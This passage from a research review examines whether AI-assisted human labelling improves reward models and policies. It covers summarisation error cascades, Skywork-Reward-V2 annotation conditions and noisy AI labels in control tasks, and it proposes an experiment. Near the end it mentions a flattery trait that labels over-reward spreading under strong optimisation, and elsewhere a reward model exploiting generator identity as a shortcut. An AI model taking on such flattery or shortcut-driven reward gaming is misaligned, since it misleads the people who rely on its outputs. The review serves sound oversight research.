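In the study, training on only the opening passages of each book and a single summary combining them worked about as well as training on every level, and the last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Labels at the higher levels depend on more layers of model-written text, so mistakes in those layers may have cancelled the benefit of the extra labels. The researchers also suspect that training changed the model's summaries, so it later had to work from inputs unlike those it had trained on.

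The study also includes an example of a mistake that raters can't catch. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model summarised this as a marriage proposal. Raters at the next level would read only that there was a proposal. Their instructions told them to judge each summary against the text in front of them, so they would count a summary that repeated the mistake as accurate. Every rater would make the same error, and only someone who had read the book would notice.

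### Preference labels made with AI tools

*Skywork-Reward-V2* comes closer to a controlled comparison. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions. They added each set to the same starting data, trained a reward model and averaged its scores on several benchmarks.

| What annotators could use | Benchmark average |
|---|---:|
| No new labels (starting reward model) | 71.0 |
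| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, with AI-written notes on what a good response needs | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

This experiment has an unaided control, at least for the reward model. Before the annotators started, the researchers trained a reward model on each of the three sets and found that the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain from unaided labels is no larger than that, and the step from 71.4 to 72.1 is only slightly larger. The 2.8-point difference between unaided labels and the full procedure is much larger.

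Even so, the improvement may not be due entirely to the AI assistants. The full procedure also required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have code run before judging it, which could have improved the labels without any AI opinion. The same people worked in all three conditions, so practice could have improved the results of whichever came last. The benchmarks may also have favoured agreement with AI, because one took its labels from GPT-4's ratings and the annotators could consult GPT-4o.

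Liu and colleagues had language models judge each response correct or incorrect before the annotator saw it, to save time on pairs with an objective answer. In the fact-checking study, showing raters a verdict along with other AI output caused them to rely too much on the AI. Liu and colleagues did not report how annotators did when the verdict was wrong, so the higher average could hide a new systematic error.

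Human guidance improved the reward model beyond what AI labelling achieved alone. After eight rounds of filtering and correcting an early version of the dataset, the model scored 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 without it. The people involved had AI tools, so this compares assisted people with AI alone.

The researchers also trained policies with reinforcement learning. The new 8-billion-parameter reward model raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on four chat benchmarks to 40.9, compared with 31.6 for an earlier Skywork reward model of the same size. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 52.3 with the new reward model and 45.9 with the earlier one. But the new reward model had learned from 26 million curated pairs, most of which no person had checked. The researchers did not train a separate policy for each labelling condition, so the gain can't be attributed to AI assistance for raters.

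### Policies trained on AI labels

In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) used language models instead of human raters to compare successive positions in simple control tasks, then trained agents on the resulting scores. Their control used error-free rankings rather than human labels. The table shows the results for a grid world in which the agent must find a key and open a door. The third column assumes that the mistakes were random flips among the 3,500 labels.

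| Labeller | Labels correct | Worth in error-free labels | Reward model correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3 8B | 54% | about 20 | 55% |
| Mixtral | 65% | about 320 | 74% |
| Llama-3 70B | 89% | about 2,100 | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 98% | about 3,200 | 98% |

Agents trained on labels from the two weaker models failed to learn the task, and also failed when there were two doors. The reward model trained on Mixtral's labels was more accurate than the labels themselves, so some of the errors had averaged out, but not enough to produce a working policy.

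Lin and colleagues reduced the harm from wrong labels by rewarding the agent for the change in score from one position to the next. When a labeller contradicts itself about two positions, the two scores end up close together and the reward is near zero, so the agent receives little misleading feedback. This wouldn't help with copied mistakes, because labellers who all make the same mistake don't contradict each other.

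*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) provides the best template for comparing assisted and unaided labels. It fitted one reward model to production-quality human labels and another to 5,000 pairs that a Claude model had labelled without human supervision, then trained an assistant against each. The two assistants performed about equally well when scored by a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus. That reward model came from the same family as the labeller and may have shared some of the labeller's errors. The experiment compared human labels with labels made without people, so it can't show how assistance changes human labels.

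*IsoVRBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison for reward models that score videos, again without assisted raters. A reward model trained on labels constructed by a fixed procedure scored 1.7 to 5.2 points lower on three benchmarks than one trained on human labels, but 3.8 points higher on a fourth. The fourth benchmark included videos from two generators that were missing from the human-labelled training data, and the reward model trained on human labels underrated the videos from both. In existing preference benchmarks, knowing which generator made each video is enough to predict 74 to 78% of the labels. A reward model can therefore do well on outputs from familiar generators by recognising the generator, so a fair test needs outputs from unfamiliar ones.

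### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained the same policy on assisted and unassisted human labels, and no other published study that did so has come to light. The experiment would not be complicated:

1. Sample 5,000 pairs of responses from one starting policy, and assign raters by chance to judge them with or without the assistant. Collect three votes per pair in each group.
2. Fit a reward model to each set of labels, using the same starting model and settings, and repeat with several random seeds.
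3. Train policies against each reward model at low, medium and high optimisation pressure.
4. Ask experts who have never seen the assistant's output to compare the policies' responses to new prompts, without telling them which policy wrote which.
5. Collect new labels on the trained policies' responses and repeat the comparison.

The labels would be affordable. Liu and colleagues estimate that each annotated pair cost them between $0.10 and $0.70, and their team of fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At those rates, the 30,000 judgements in the first step would take 10 to 15 weeks and cost $3,000 to $21,000, not including the expert comparisons.

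Assistance often slows raters down, so the experiment should also include an unaided group that works for the same total time as the assisted group and labels more pairs. Training a policy on the assistant's verdicts alone would show whether the raters added anything to them. Comparing an assistant from the policy's model family with an unrelated one would measure the effect of blind spots that the assistant and policy share.

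The range of optimisation pressures tested matters most. If assistance mainly removes random error, the policy trained on assisted labels should do at least as well at every pressure as the one trained on unassisted labels. If raters copy the AI's mistakes, the policy trained on assisted labels may do better at low pressure but worse as the pressure rises. As in the earlier example of flattery, a trait that the labels favour slightly more than they should may barely spread at low pressure and become common at high pressure, so an experiment that stopped after light training would probably miss the problem.
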